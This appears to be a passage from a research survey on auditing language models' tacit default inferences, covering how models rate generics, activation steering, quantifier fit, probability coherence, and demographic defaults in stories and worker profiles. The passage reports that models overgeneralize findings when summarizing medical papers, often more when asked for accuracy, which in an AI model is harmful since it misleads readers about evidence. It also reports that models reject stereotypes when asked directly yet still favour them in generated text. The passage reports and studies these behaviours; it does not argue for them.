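If the auditor can see the probabilities of the possible answers, an expected rating is more informative than the single number the model writes, because it also reflects how close the model came to giving a different one. The expected rating is the sum of each possible answer multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model gives 40% to +1, 35% to +2 and 25% to +3. At temperature zero it writes +1, but its expected rating is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.85. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between written and expected ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. Qwen3-8B nearly always wrote its most probable answer,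 while OLMo 3 7B did so for only 58% of the items on one question. Part of that gap arises because a model writes some numbers in pieces, and the most probable first piece may not begin the most probable number.

The second measure is the average log-probability of the words "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". It doesn't require a model to understand a question or a rating scale, and earlier research on other topics found that word probabilities can reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers. For generics, though, these log-probabilities correlated with people's acceptance of the sentences at only 0.39 to 0.46 in the same six models, compared with 0.51 to 0.84 for the models' ratings.

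Ratings and word probabilities can disagree because a rating is a judgment about a statement, while the probability of "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes" is a prediction of how a writer who has begun with that word will continue. Writers seldom mention that mosquitoes have legs, although nearly all mosquitoes do, and often mention what makes mosquitoes different from other insects. Consistent with this explanation, the word probabilities for sentences that attribute a property to a kind look like estimates of prevalence, P(G | F), but depended more on cue validity, P(F | G), in five of the six models.

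*Quantifying Generalizations* (Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi, 2024) suggests a different explanation, based on experiments with people. People's considered judgment is that "most postmen carry mail" is plausible and "few postmen carry mail" is not. Their immediate brain responses to the words do not reverse in the same way when "few" replaces "most", and depend mainly on whether postmen typically carry mail. The paper likens a model's surprisal to the immediate response, and the model's prompted answer to the considered judgment. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not establish that a language model has two corresponding processes.

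### The human rule for accepting generics

To interpret a model's ratings, one needs to know what determines people's. Ryu, Yang and Park published a study in 2022 in which people rated 84 generics, and Abassy and colleagues use it as their standard. For the 64 generics that attribute a property to a kind, such as "ducks lay eggs", the ratings fit this equation:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

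A is acceptability (−3 to +3), P is prevalence (0 to 100), and C is cue validity (−3 to +3). The last term makes prevalence and cue validity each matter less when the other is high.

If people expect 10% of a kind's members to have a property, and the property's cue validity is 2, the predicted rating is −1.81 + 0.4 + 2.32 − 0.2 = 0.71, so people mildly accept the generic. If the cue validity is 0, the predicted rating is −1.81 + 0.4 = −1.41, so they reject the generic. The table adds two higher values of prevalence.

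| Prevalence | Predicted rating with C = 0 | Predicted rating with C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 1.51 |
| 90 | 1.79 | 2.31 |

At a prevalence of 10, the higher cue validity adds 2.12 points, but at 90 it adds only 0.52.

The equation also shows that acceptance can reveal little about prevalence. With C = 2, it becomes A = 0.51 + 0.02P, which is positive at any prevalence. With C = 0, the rating is positive only when prevalence is above about 45. So we can't tell just from a person's acceptance of "Fs are Gs" whether they expect the next F to be G. The prevalence question is much closer to a default inference, because people answering it estimate how likely a particular duck is to lay eggs.

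The equation is an approximation. It accounts for 55% of the variation in people's average ratings, and extreme values can produce a predicted rating outside the scale. It does not apply to the other 20 generics, which place one kind within another, as in "dogs are mammals". People's acceptance of those depended mainly on prevalence.

### How twelve models rate generics

Abassy and colleagues put the same questions to twelve models. Six were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were larger models that answer directly, including GPT-4.1. The other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, reason before answering. The test used the 84 generics from the human study and 732 from ConGen, a collection that Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues assembled from web text and Reddit comments in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024).

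The models followed the human rule, but more weakly. Both prevalence and cue validity usually raised their ratings. To test whether each factor mattered less when the other was high, Abassy and colleagues ran four analyses for each model, which gave 48 estimates. Of these, 43 matched the direction found in people, but only 14 were statistically significant. None was significant in the opposite direction. The larger models showed the pattern more clearly.

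Prevalence and cue validity explained 3% to 42% of the variation in each model's ratings of the 64 human-rated items, compared with 55% for people. This comparison favours people, because the human figures are averages over many participants, while each model gave one whole number per question. In most of the smaller models, the human pattern became stronger when averages over several models replaced the model's own noisy estimates of prevalence and cue validity.

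The next table shows how closely five of the models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings of the 64 items.

| Model | Acceptability | Prevalence | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The two reasoning models agree with people about prevalence slightly more closely than Gemma 2 9B does, but their acceptability ratings are much less human-like. An auditor who looked only at acceptability ratings might wrongly conclude that Qwen3.8-Flash has unusual expectations about ducks and mosquitoes, when it mainly has a different standard for accepting sentences about them.

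Part of that standard concerns whether a property is characteristic of the kind. In almost every model, characteristic properties received higher ratings than prevalence and cue validity would predict. Whether a property is striking or dangerous made little difference, even though the models recognised which properties were striking. Psychologists have argued that people accept generics about dangerous properties on little evidence, but a 2026 experiment found an effect of danger only at intermediate prevalence, so these qualities may also matter less to people than psychologists thought.

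Factual accuracy was the strongest predictor, with the largest weight in nearly every analysis. Abassy and colleagues identified it by asking the six smaller models to explain their ratings. Explanations that ended in acceptance often contained words such as "correct" and "fact", while those that ended in rejection contained "incorrect", "generalization" and "implies all". All twelve models then rated how accurate each statement was and whether it claimed more than the facts support. On the ConGen sentences, adding accuracy often doubled the share of variation explained, and accuracy accounted for nearly everything that prevalence, cue validity and the other psychological factors had explained.

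This result is less informative than it looks, because one rating may predict the other mainly because the questions are so similar. "How accurate is this statement?" is close to "how acceptable is this sentence?", and both used the same numerical scale. The questions are not identical, however, and models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate. This can be reasonable. For example, "Humans are over three years old" is true of most people but is still a poor generalization.

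For an audit, the most important exception is statements about people. Like the human participants, the models estimated that most engineers are male, but they rated "engineers are male" as inaccurate and as claiming too much. On average, each of the twelve models rejected the human study's generalizations about people more than the equation would predict from that model's own estimates of prevalence and cue validity. Human participants showed the same tendency less strongly. The models may give such statements low ratings because they avoid endorsing stereotypes, while the underlying expectation remains.

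### Shifting a model's internal states

Correlations between ratings cannot show which factors a model uses. A model that responded only to accuracy would still seem to respond to prevalence, because statements about common properties tend to be true. Abassy and colleagues therefore intervened inside the six smaller models, whose weights are public.

As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word at each layer. Abassy and colleagues recorded these hidden states while a model processed questions about each factor, such as prevalence or accuracy. For each factor, they used regression to find the direction in which the states changed as the model's rating for that factor rose, with the other factors held constant. They then gave the model the acceptability question, moved its hidden state along one of these directions, and measured the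 change in its expected rating.

They also ran a more realistic version, in which hidden states moved only by amounts that occur between actual statements. For each factor, they gave statements from the bottom quarter of the ratings the positions of statements from the top quarter, then did the reverse. The table gives the lowest and highest effects among the six models, in points on the acceptability scale.

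| Direction | Effect per unit of push | Effect of swapping positions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | +0.59 to +2.50 | +0.05 to +1.79 |
| Prevalence | +0.47 to +1.82 | +0.11 to +0.72 |
| Cue validity | +0.30 to +1.81 | +0.04 to +0.58 |
| Characteristic of the kind | +0.18 to +1.52 | 0.00 to +0.40 |
| Strikingness | +0.22 to +0.51 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| Claims too much | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
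| Random direction | −0.09 to +0.11 | 0.00 to +0.02 |

The direction for claiming too much is a useful control. Its question used the same scale from −3 to +3, so if the directions merely encoded "give a higher number", pushing along this one would have raised the acceptability rating. Instead, pushing along it lowered the rating in every model. The swaps also help to explain why strikingness had a clear effect only when the push was far larger than the differences between real statements.

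An auditor could not get this causal evidence from outputs alone. But the experiment covered only six small models and pushed along one direction at one layer at a time, and a model may respond to a push along a direction it normally uses little. The experiment also measured only ratings, and did not test whether a model pushed towards accepting "mosquitoes carry malaria" becomes more likely to conclude that a particular mosquito carries malaria.

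### Finding the quantifier that fits best

Word probabilities can also show which quantifier best fits a generic. If "all" fits better than "some", the model may treat the generalization as strong.

Collacciani and colleagues tested language models on 1,837 sentences, each labelled with the quantifier people would choose, from "no unicycles clean dishes" to "all whales are mammals". They added each of five quantifiers to every sentence and computed the average surprisal of each resulting sentence. Versions with "some", "most" or "all" usually had the lowest surprisal, even when the sentence is true only with "no" or "few". Prompting gave different but also inaccurate results. When asked to choose the most truthful version, Mistral picked "some" for 82% of the sentences people had labelled "some", but never picked "most" for those labelled "most".

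Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues changed what they measured. Their score, which they call p-acceptability, ignores the surprisal of the quantifier and the subject. For "tigers have stripes", it works like this:

1. Write four versions, which begin "all tigers", "most tigers", "some tigers" and just "tigers".
2. For each version, compute the average surprisal of the words after the verb. Here there is only one, "stripes".
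3. Choose the version in which this average is lowest.

Suppose a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.30 after "all tigers have", 0.25 after "most tigers have", 0.10 after "some tigers have" and 0.20 after "tigers have". The surprisals (negative natural logarithms) are 1.20, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61, so the "all" version fits best. Because the scored word is the same each time, its length and general frequency cannot favour one version.

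ConGen contains 2,873 sentences, each with its surrounding text. Of these, 970 are generics and the rest begin with "all", "most" or "some". As a check, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues removed the quantifiers and used the score to recover them. For each type of sentence, the original form fitted best most often.

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues then had the models choose among only the three explicit quantifiers for each generic. "All" and "most" each fitted best for about 40% of the ConGen generics, and "some" for about 18%. In a much larger collection, "some" fitted best for about 23% with their largest model. They count the generics that "some" fits best as weak, meaning that they express a property that only a minority of the kind has, and conclude that almost one generic in five is weak.

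That estimate depends on treating "some" as a sign of low prevalence. Abassy and colleagues' results support this. In nearly every model they tested, the generics that "some" fitted best had the lowest average prevalence, and those that "all" fitted best had the highest. Individual cases are less convincing. One published example for "some" is "ocean currents carry water over long distances", which seems true of most ocean currents. "Some" may fit well there because writers often use it with such phrases. Nobody checked the prevalence of each property independently.

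The score also recovered the original form of generics about 20 percentage points more often when the model was given the preceding 20 or so word pieces, roughly a sentence. Context from unrelated documents did not help, and the preceding context helped much less for sentences with explicit quantifiers. The shares of "all", "most" and "some" hardly changed, so context helped to show that a bare generic was appropriate but did not change how strong a generalization it expressed. An auditor who tests sentences in isolation may still miss what a generic contributes in a real text.

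Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also applied the method to 504 stereotypes about real groups and invented ones such as "craguils". "All" was the most common best fit for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. Rewording a negative stereotype about a real group as "people who are…" shifted the best fit towards "some". For real groups, "all" was the best fit less often with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B than with the original model. But for negative statements about invented groups, "all" was still often the best fit with the tuned version, even after the rewording.

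This suggests that training against stereotypes may not carry over to unfamiliar groups. It does not show that the model infers that every craguil is a murderer. Hostile texts often use the form "all Xs are…", and a model that had learned this pattern would assign "murderers" a higher probability after "all craguils are" than after "some craguils are". To find out whether the model predicts that a particular craguil will be violent, the auditor has to ask the model about one or have it write about one.

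### Whether generics contain a hidden quantifier

Most philosophers and linguists think that generics contain a silent quantifier, which they call Gen, though few take it to mean simply "most". On this view, "ravens are black" has the same three-part structure as "most ravens are black": a quantifier, a restriction to ravens, and the property of being black. If Gen did mean "most", an auditor could translate acceptance of a generic into a claim about numbers.

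*Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to argue against the view that generics express hidden quantities. The study compared thousands of naturally occurring generics with sentences that have explicit quantifiers. The models' probabilities reflected many known facts about what quantifiers mean, as well as systematic differences between generics and their quantified counterparts. The paper argues that the view is probably wrong, because the models are sensitive to quantifiers and still treat generics differently.

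The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie made an older argument for the same conclusion. Whether a quantified sentence is true depends only on how many things fall under each description. People accept the generic "peacocks have fabulous blue-green tails", although only the males have them (Leslie uses "peacock" for both sexes). If the females had fabulous pink tails instead of brown ones, the number of peacocks with blue-green tails would be the same, but the generic would no longer seem true. Its truth therefore seems to depend on something other than numbers.

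Kirkpatrick (2024), in *Are generics quantificational?*, replies that the hidden quantifier can have a hidden restriction. The reply uses the linguist Ariel Cohen's theory that a generic is true if the probability of the property is above one half among the members of the kind that have some relevant alternative. For the sentence about tails, the relevant alternatives are strikingly coloured tails. In a group of two males and two females, only the males actually have striking tails, and both of those are blue-green, so the generic is true. If the females had pink tails, all four birds would count, and the proportion with blue-green tails would fall from all to half, which is not above one half, so the generic would be false.

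Kirkpatrick wrote before the argument from language models appeared, but a similar reply is possible. "Most peacocks" normally covers the females too, so "peacocks have blue-green tails" and "most peacocks have blue-green tails" should differ in use even if the first contains a silent quantifier with its own restriction. A mismatch with "all", "most" and "some" is therefore good evidence that a generic is not one of these words left unspoken, but weaker evidence that it contains no hidden quantifier at all. The ConGen paper itself notes that adverbs such as "generally" may be closer to what generics express.

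The reply makes the theory hard to refute, since the restriction can be chosen to suit each sentence. Cohen's theory limits this freedom by specifying which alternatives count, but much still depends on judgments about what is relevant or striking.

*The Language of Generalization* (2016) argues that generics implicitly convey predictive probabilities. In its formal model, how listeners interpret a generic depends on what they already know. The paper tested this by measuring people's background knowledge and by changing it.

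An auditor does not have to settle this dispute. There is no fixed rule for converting acceptance of a generic into a proportion if generics are not quantificational, and if they have hidden restrictions, the proportion may apply to only part of the kind. For example, someone can accept the sentence about peacocks without expecting an arbitrary peacock to have a blue-green tail, because it may be female.

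### Whether stated probabilities fit together

An auditor could avoid generics and ask a model directly for probabilities, but these would be of limited use if they contradicted each other. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested for such contradictions using 517 uncertain claims, each with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. A more specific claim cannot be more probable than the original, just as "Tweety flies and sings" cannot be more probable than "Tweety flies".

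Freedman and Toni tested seven models released in 2023 and 2024. When asked directly, the models gave the more specific claim a lower probability in only 58% of pairs on average, and the more general claim a higher one in 72%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 66% and 74%, on a smaller sample of 100 claims. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 10 percentage points for an average of 72% of the claims.

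The test of specific claims was stricter than the laws of probability because it counted a tie as an error. Freedman and Toni justify this by saying that the extra condition in each more specific claim always rules out some real possibility. But a model that answers in round numbers may give both claims 70% without making a serious error. Expectation orderings also require some ties between a conjunction and its parts.

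Freedman and Toni also calculated finer-grained ratings by averaging GPT-4o's five most likely numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In one example, the most likely answer was 95, with a probability of about 0.80, and the next was 90, with about 0.18. The weighted average of all five was 94. With this method, GPT-4o gave the specific claim a lower probability in 76% of pairs instead of 66%. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from rounding, though about a quarter of the pairs still failed.

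*The Language of Generalization* suggests that people's well-known errors with probabilities may come from difficulty with explicit numbers. A language model could have the same difficulty, so its choices might be more consistent than the percentages it gives. The highly capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested gave fairly consistent answers to many differently framed questions about the same case.

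These contradictions matter when an auditor uses a probability threshold to decide what counts as a default. With a threshold of 80%, a model that gives 75% to "Tweety flies" and 82% to "Tweety flies and sings" would have the default that Tweety flies and sings but not the default that Tweety flies, which violates right weakening. A model might also give 70% to "Tweety flies" and 60% to "Tweety does not fly", and an auditor who asked only one of the two questions would miss the contradiction.

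### From a rating to an inference

A high rating for "Fs are Gs" isn't by itself evidence that a model infers G when it learns only F, because the rating may come from cue validity, as the human equation predicts for "mosquitoes carry malaria". A low rating isn't evidence that the inference is absent either, as the sentence about engineers shows. Asking the model both how likely an F is to be G and how likely a G is to be F helps to separate these cases. The figures in this table are invented.

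| Statement | Rating of the generic | If it is an F, how likely is it to be G? | If it is G, how likely is it to be an F? | Probable interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins fly | +3 | 98 | −1 | The model expects a robin to fly. |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | +2 | 5 | +3 | The property identifies the kind, and there is no default. |
| Engineers are male | −2 | 80 | −2 | The model rejects the statement but may have the default. |

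The auditor can then test the suspected defaults by telling the model that Alex is an engineer and asking whether Alex is male. The question can be worded in several ways, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. If word probabilities are available, the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unknown" as replies are more useful than the probability of the sentence "engineers are male".

None of the studies described here compared a model's ratings of generics with the yes-or-no conclusions it drew about individuals, so it is unclear how often the two diverge in current models. Ratings are still a quick way to screen a long list of statements, but an auditor who followed up only the highly rated ones would miss the defaults that a model rejects when asked. Models also tend to rate scientific generics as more generalizable than people do. Even a stated likelihood of 80 doesn't tell an auditor what the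 model will write when nobody has asked about likelihood. For example, it might call the engineer in a story "he" every time, or avoid the pronoun.

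## Generalizations in summaries and open-ended text

Summaries, stories and computer programs written by chatbots often contain generalizations or assumptions that the user didn't request. A summary may turn a finding about one group of patients into a general claim about a drug, and a story about an engineer usually makes the engineer a man or a woman. These texts are closer to ordinary use than ratings of how acceptable a sentence is, which people seldom ask for, but it is harder to tell why a model wrote them as it did.

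### Summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as generalized if it had any of three features:

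- It was a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", instead of a claim about the participants or a stated share of them.
- It was in the present tense, so that a treatment "lowers" a risk instead of having lowered it in the study.
- It recommended an action, such as prescribing the treatment.

Two researchers coded the texts. A third coded 100 of them without knowing their source and mostly agreed. The researchers counted a summary as overgeneralized if it contained a generalized conclusion and the original did not. They did not assess whether the original study justified its own conclusions.

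The table gives the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
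| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization more common in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one, but they did not test that explanation. They also tried only one such instruction, and small changes in wording can change results a lot, as they did in the tests with stated rules. All ten models are from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

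For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those that medical experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio sounds larger than the difference in shares. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, the same ratio would mean that about 76% of the models' did. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have generalized more.

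A breakdown for the four older models suggests that much of the effect comes from changes in tense. Under every prompt, the number of overgeneralized summaries equaled the number that changed the past tense to the present. "The drug reduces strokes" is a broader claim than "the drug reduced strokes", but summaries are also commonly written in the present tense. Still, the shift was not random, since in ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the medical abstracts, 48 conclusions became broader under the simple request and only 3 became narrower.

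Even a clear overgeneralization goes from particular patients to a general statement, so it is not a default inference. To test whether a model has the default, an auditor would have to describe a new patient who takes the drug and see what the model infers.

### How models and people interpret scientific generics

Models may write broad summaries partly because they rate broad claims as better supported than people do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 responses per model) rated 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

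Each group rated how widely the conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's, in scale points.

| Group | Generalizability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
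| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The two groups of specialists were more cautious than laypeople, and the models were less cautious. Replacing the generic with the past tense lowered psychologists' generalizability ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, but lowered the models' ratings by 0.20 and 0.28 points less than laypeople's. If a model treats "reduced" as nearly as general as "reduces", it may be less likely to preserve the past tense in a summary.

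When asked in a separate question how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek chose it 4% of the time, although it had rated generics as even more generalizable than ChatGPT-5 had. A model that rates generics as highly generalizable therefore may not prefer to write them.

Peters and colleagues warn that a model's answers to survey questions show only stable patterns in how it responds to certain inputs, not beliefs or intentions. They also acknowledge that their question did not separate how broad a sentence sounds from how far the finding extends. The 50 responses from each model measure how much that one model varies, so they are not comparable to responses from 50 people. Some of the high ratings may be reasonable, because DeepSeek often cited related research and several of the findings, such as the one about statins,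 have a lot of evidence behind them.

### Details that the prompt leaves open

Auditors can get closer to tacit defaults by leaving an attribute out of a prompt and counting what the model fills in. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this with age in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B for 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. The prompts requested a story for "a person", "a younger adult" or "an older adult", and each version produced 198 stories.

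When the prompt said only "a person", the median age of the main character was 30. Only 6% of these 198 characters were between 40 and 59, and 15 were 60 or over, all in Gemini's stories. The median was 23 for "a younger adult" and 72 for "an older adult". In *The Personality Trap* (2026), invented people with no specified attributes had a similar average age, 28 to 32.

Most of the stories did not state an age, so Sojib and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimate it from clues such as career stage and grandchildren. The estimates could have reflected that model's assumptions about age, but the median age was also 30 in the 24% of stories that stated one.

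Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, studied gender and race on a much larger scale. They had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini 2.5 for 89%.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the profiles favoured the gender that is in the minority in the real workforce, usually women. Women make up 23% of American chefs but 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. In Gemini's profiles, 78% of engineers were women, compared with 15% in the workforce. Neither labour statistics nor traditional stereotypes easily explain these results, and van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers tuned some models to produce more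 diverse characters.

Their prompt required a gender for every worker, which affects what the count means. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) separates two quantities that a single percentage can hide:

ρ = the share of outputs that reveal the attribute at all

q(a) = the share of those outputs in which the attribute has the value a

Suppose that 10 of 100 stories about a nurse reveal the nurse's gender, and that 9 of those 10 nurses are women. Then q(woman) is 0.9 but ρ is 0.1, so the model usually leaves the gender unstated. The measure p_w(G | F) in the working definition of a tacit default corresponds to q, and an auditor should report ρ beside it. A required field raises ρ to 1. In the audit of legal and institutional defaults, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* found that forcing a single answer made models commit to one country's institutions more often but did not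 change the link between the user's language and the assumed country.

### Asking directly and letting the model choose

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models' direct answers with their choices in longer texts for 22 occupations and household tasks. They first asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each one. They then asked eight models the same question and, separately, asked them to write material such as film and podcast scripts about a person in each role. Scores ran from −2 (men) to +2 (women).

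When asked directly, the five general-purpose models agreed well with the people surveyed, with an average correlation of 0.81. In the scripts, the eight models' scores shifted towards men by an average of 0.72 points. The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant for English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria, so testing only in English would have missed most of it.

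Part of this shift comes from the scoring. A model that answers "most often men" to the direct question scores −1, and if it then writes about a man in every script, it scores −2. Both scores are consistent with the same default, because a character in a script can't be "most often" a man. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to three values to match the scripts, about three quarters of the shift remained.

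The same gap appears in choices that don't involve people. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to start coding projects without naming a programming language. They chose five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 58% of cases, and no model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. The models' recommendations for these projects poorly predicted which languages they used. The need for speed should have been an exception to "programs are written in Python", as penguins are to "birds fly", but the models often used the default anyway.

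### Choosing a comparison rate

If well over half of the chefs a model writes about are women, an auditor can conclude that the model favours women in that role without consulting an outside figure. Claiming that the model exaggerates or distorts something does require an outside figure, and the choice of figure can change the conclusion. *Who Should Be Generated?* points out that an auditor cannot determine what a model ought to produce from repeated outputs, which can only estimate what it does produce.

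In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a named character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred gender from the names. Women usually made up 65% to just over 80% of a model's characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. By this comparison, one of two in the paper, the models seem to have reversed the traditional stereotypes.

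Although the models added women to nearly every occupation, they largely kept the stereotyped order. Chen and colleagues ranked each model's occupations from most male to most female and compared the ranking with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to the ratings than to the statistics.

A third comparison, with a character whose occupation is unspecified, helps to separate a default about lawyers from a habit that affects all characters. The difference to compute is

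p(woman | lawyer) − p(woman | person)

Suppose a model writes 80% of lawyers as women, compared with 75% of people whose occupation isn't given and 10% of truck drivers. Specifying that someone is a lawyer raises the share of women only 5 percentage points above the 75% baseline. Specifying that someone is a truck driver lowers it by 65 points, so that occupation has a large effect.

### What sampling does to the counts

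Even if every nurse in a thousand stories is a woman, the model may not take all nurses to be women. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. It chose A every time. But when they asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

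Raising the temperature does not solve this. Let g be the gap between the scores that the model computes for its two leading answers. At temperature T, the odds of the first against the second are

e^(g/T)

For some of the tasks, g was about 14. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest the provider allowed, the odds would be e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of nearly 17.

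Lowering the temperature exaggerates small preferences. If a single word determines the character's gender, a model that picks a woman 70% of the time at temperature 1 would do so about 84% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. It would meet a threshold of 0.8 at temperature 0.5 but not at temperature 1. Temperature also affects more complex features of a text. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. An auditor should therefore report the temperature, and should treat the count as a measure of what the model writes, not of how common it would estimate the attribute to be if asked.

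Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. In all three model families they compared, the original model reproduced the requested proportions poorly, but better than the version with this training. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found the same weakness with gender. Five models were told to make 50.5% of the people they described women, and four of them produced 97% to 100% women. Because these models were given explicit proportions, their outputs are poor evidence of any assumption about who people are.

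### Whether the text marks the unexpected case

People are more likely to mention a banana's colour if it is blue than if it is yellow. In the same way, a model that writes "a male nurse" but never "a female nurse" seems to treat the man as the exception. Such wording can reveal an expectation that we would miss if we only counted the men and women in the text. For example, a model trained to write about many female engineers might still call them "female engineers" while calling the men just "engineers".

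One of the stories about older people, by Llama, contains the words "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". In another, by GPT-5, a woman learns to give presentations without apologising for her age. The prompts asked for older characters, so mentions of age are unsurprising, but "despite" also implies that older people are normally not eager for change. "Despite" works here like the "but" in Gärdenfors's analysis. Sojib and colleagues give these as examples but do not report how often such phrases occur.

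Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, searched two large collections of text and found no strong evidence that writers mention gender mainly when it is unusual for the job. Writers mentioned it more often for occupations that women dominate. A model trained on such text may mention gender often when writing about nurses, whether the nurse is a man or a woman, so the useful comparison is between men and women in the same occupation. If "male" appears in 30 of 100 texts about male nurses and "female" in 1 of 100 about female nurses, the difference cannot come from nursing as a topic.

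A model's default can outweigh an explicit cue. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) had a model continue a sentence that began "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", where "his" is a cue that the nurse is a man. In nine continuations, the nurse still came across as a woman. In one of them, he had been a patient and she had been his nurse. Nine examples do not establish how often this happens.

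### Style, training and the request

Gemini named 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur. Under the working definition, "older characters in stories are called Arthur" is one of its firmest defaults, but we wouldn't expect Gemini to conclude that an elderly neighbour is called Arthur, because the name is a habit of storytelling. The age of 30 could partly be such a habit too, since a young adult may suit a plot about saving money or finding a job.

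Training can produce similar patterns. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, which predates the methods developers now use to make models helpful and harmless, gave 82% of its stories a male main character. They suggest that these methods caused the later shift to female main characters, but GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for this. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) describes another influence. When models give an example of a category, it often lies between what they describe as average and what they describe as ideal, so a frequent choice may reflect that ideal.

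Results also depend on what the model is asked to write. Chen and colleagues found mostly women in English story openings, while Kazemi and colleagues found a shift towards men in scripts, especially in languages other than English. Neither result establishes a model's general default about gender. Defaults about tasks can also be unstable. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements and found that models often met them when the prompt left them out. However, they did so inconsistently, and their performance was more likely to get worse after an update than when the prompt stated the requirements.

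Realistic texts are still the best evidence of what users will receive. If most stories about "a person" leave out everyone over 40, readers get those stories whether or not the model would infer anything about a real person's age. To show that the model has made an inference, an auditor needs some evidence that the unstated detail affects the rest of the answer.

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested for a default location by comparing how often a model sent a patient to the emergency room when the prompt gave no location and when it included a sentence placing the patient in the United States. Adding the sentence raised the rate from 20% to 97% in Chinese, but only from 30% to 40% in English, which was not a statistically significant change. The study takes this as a sign that the model already assumed an American patient when the question was in English.

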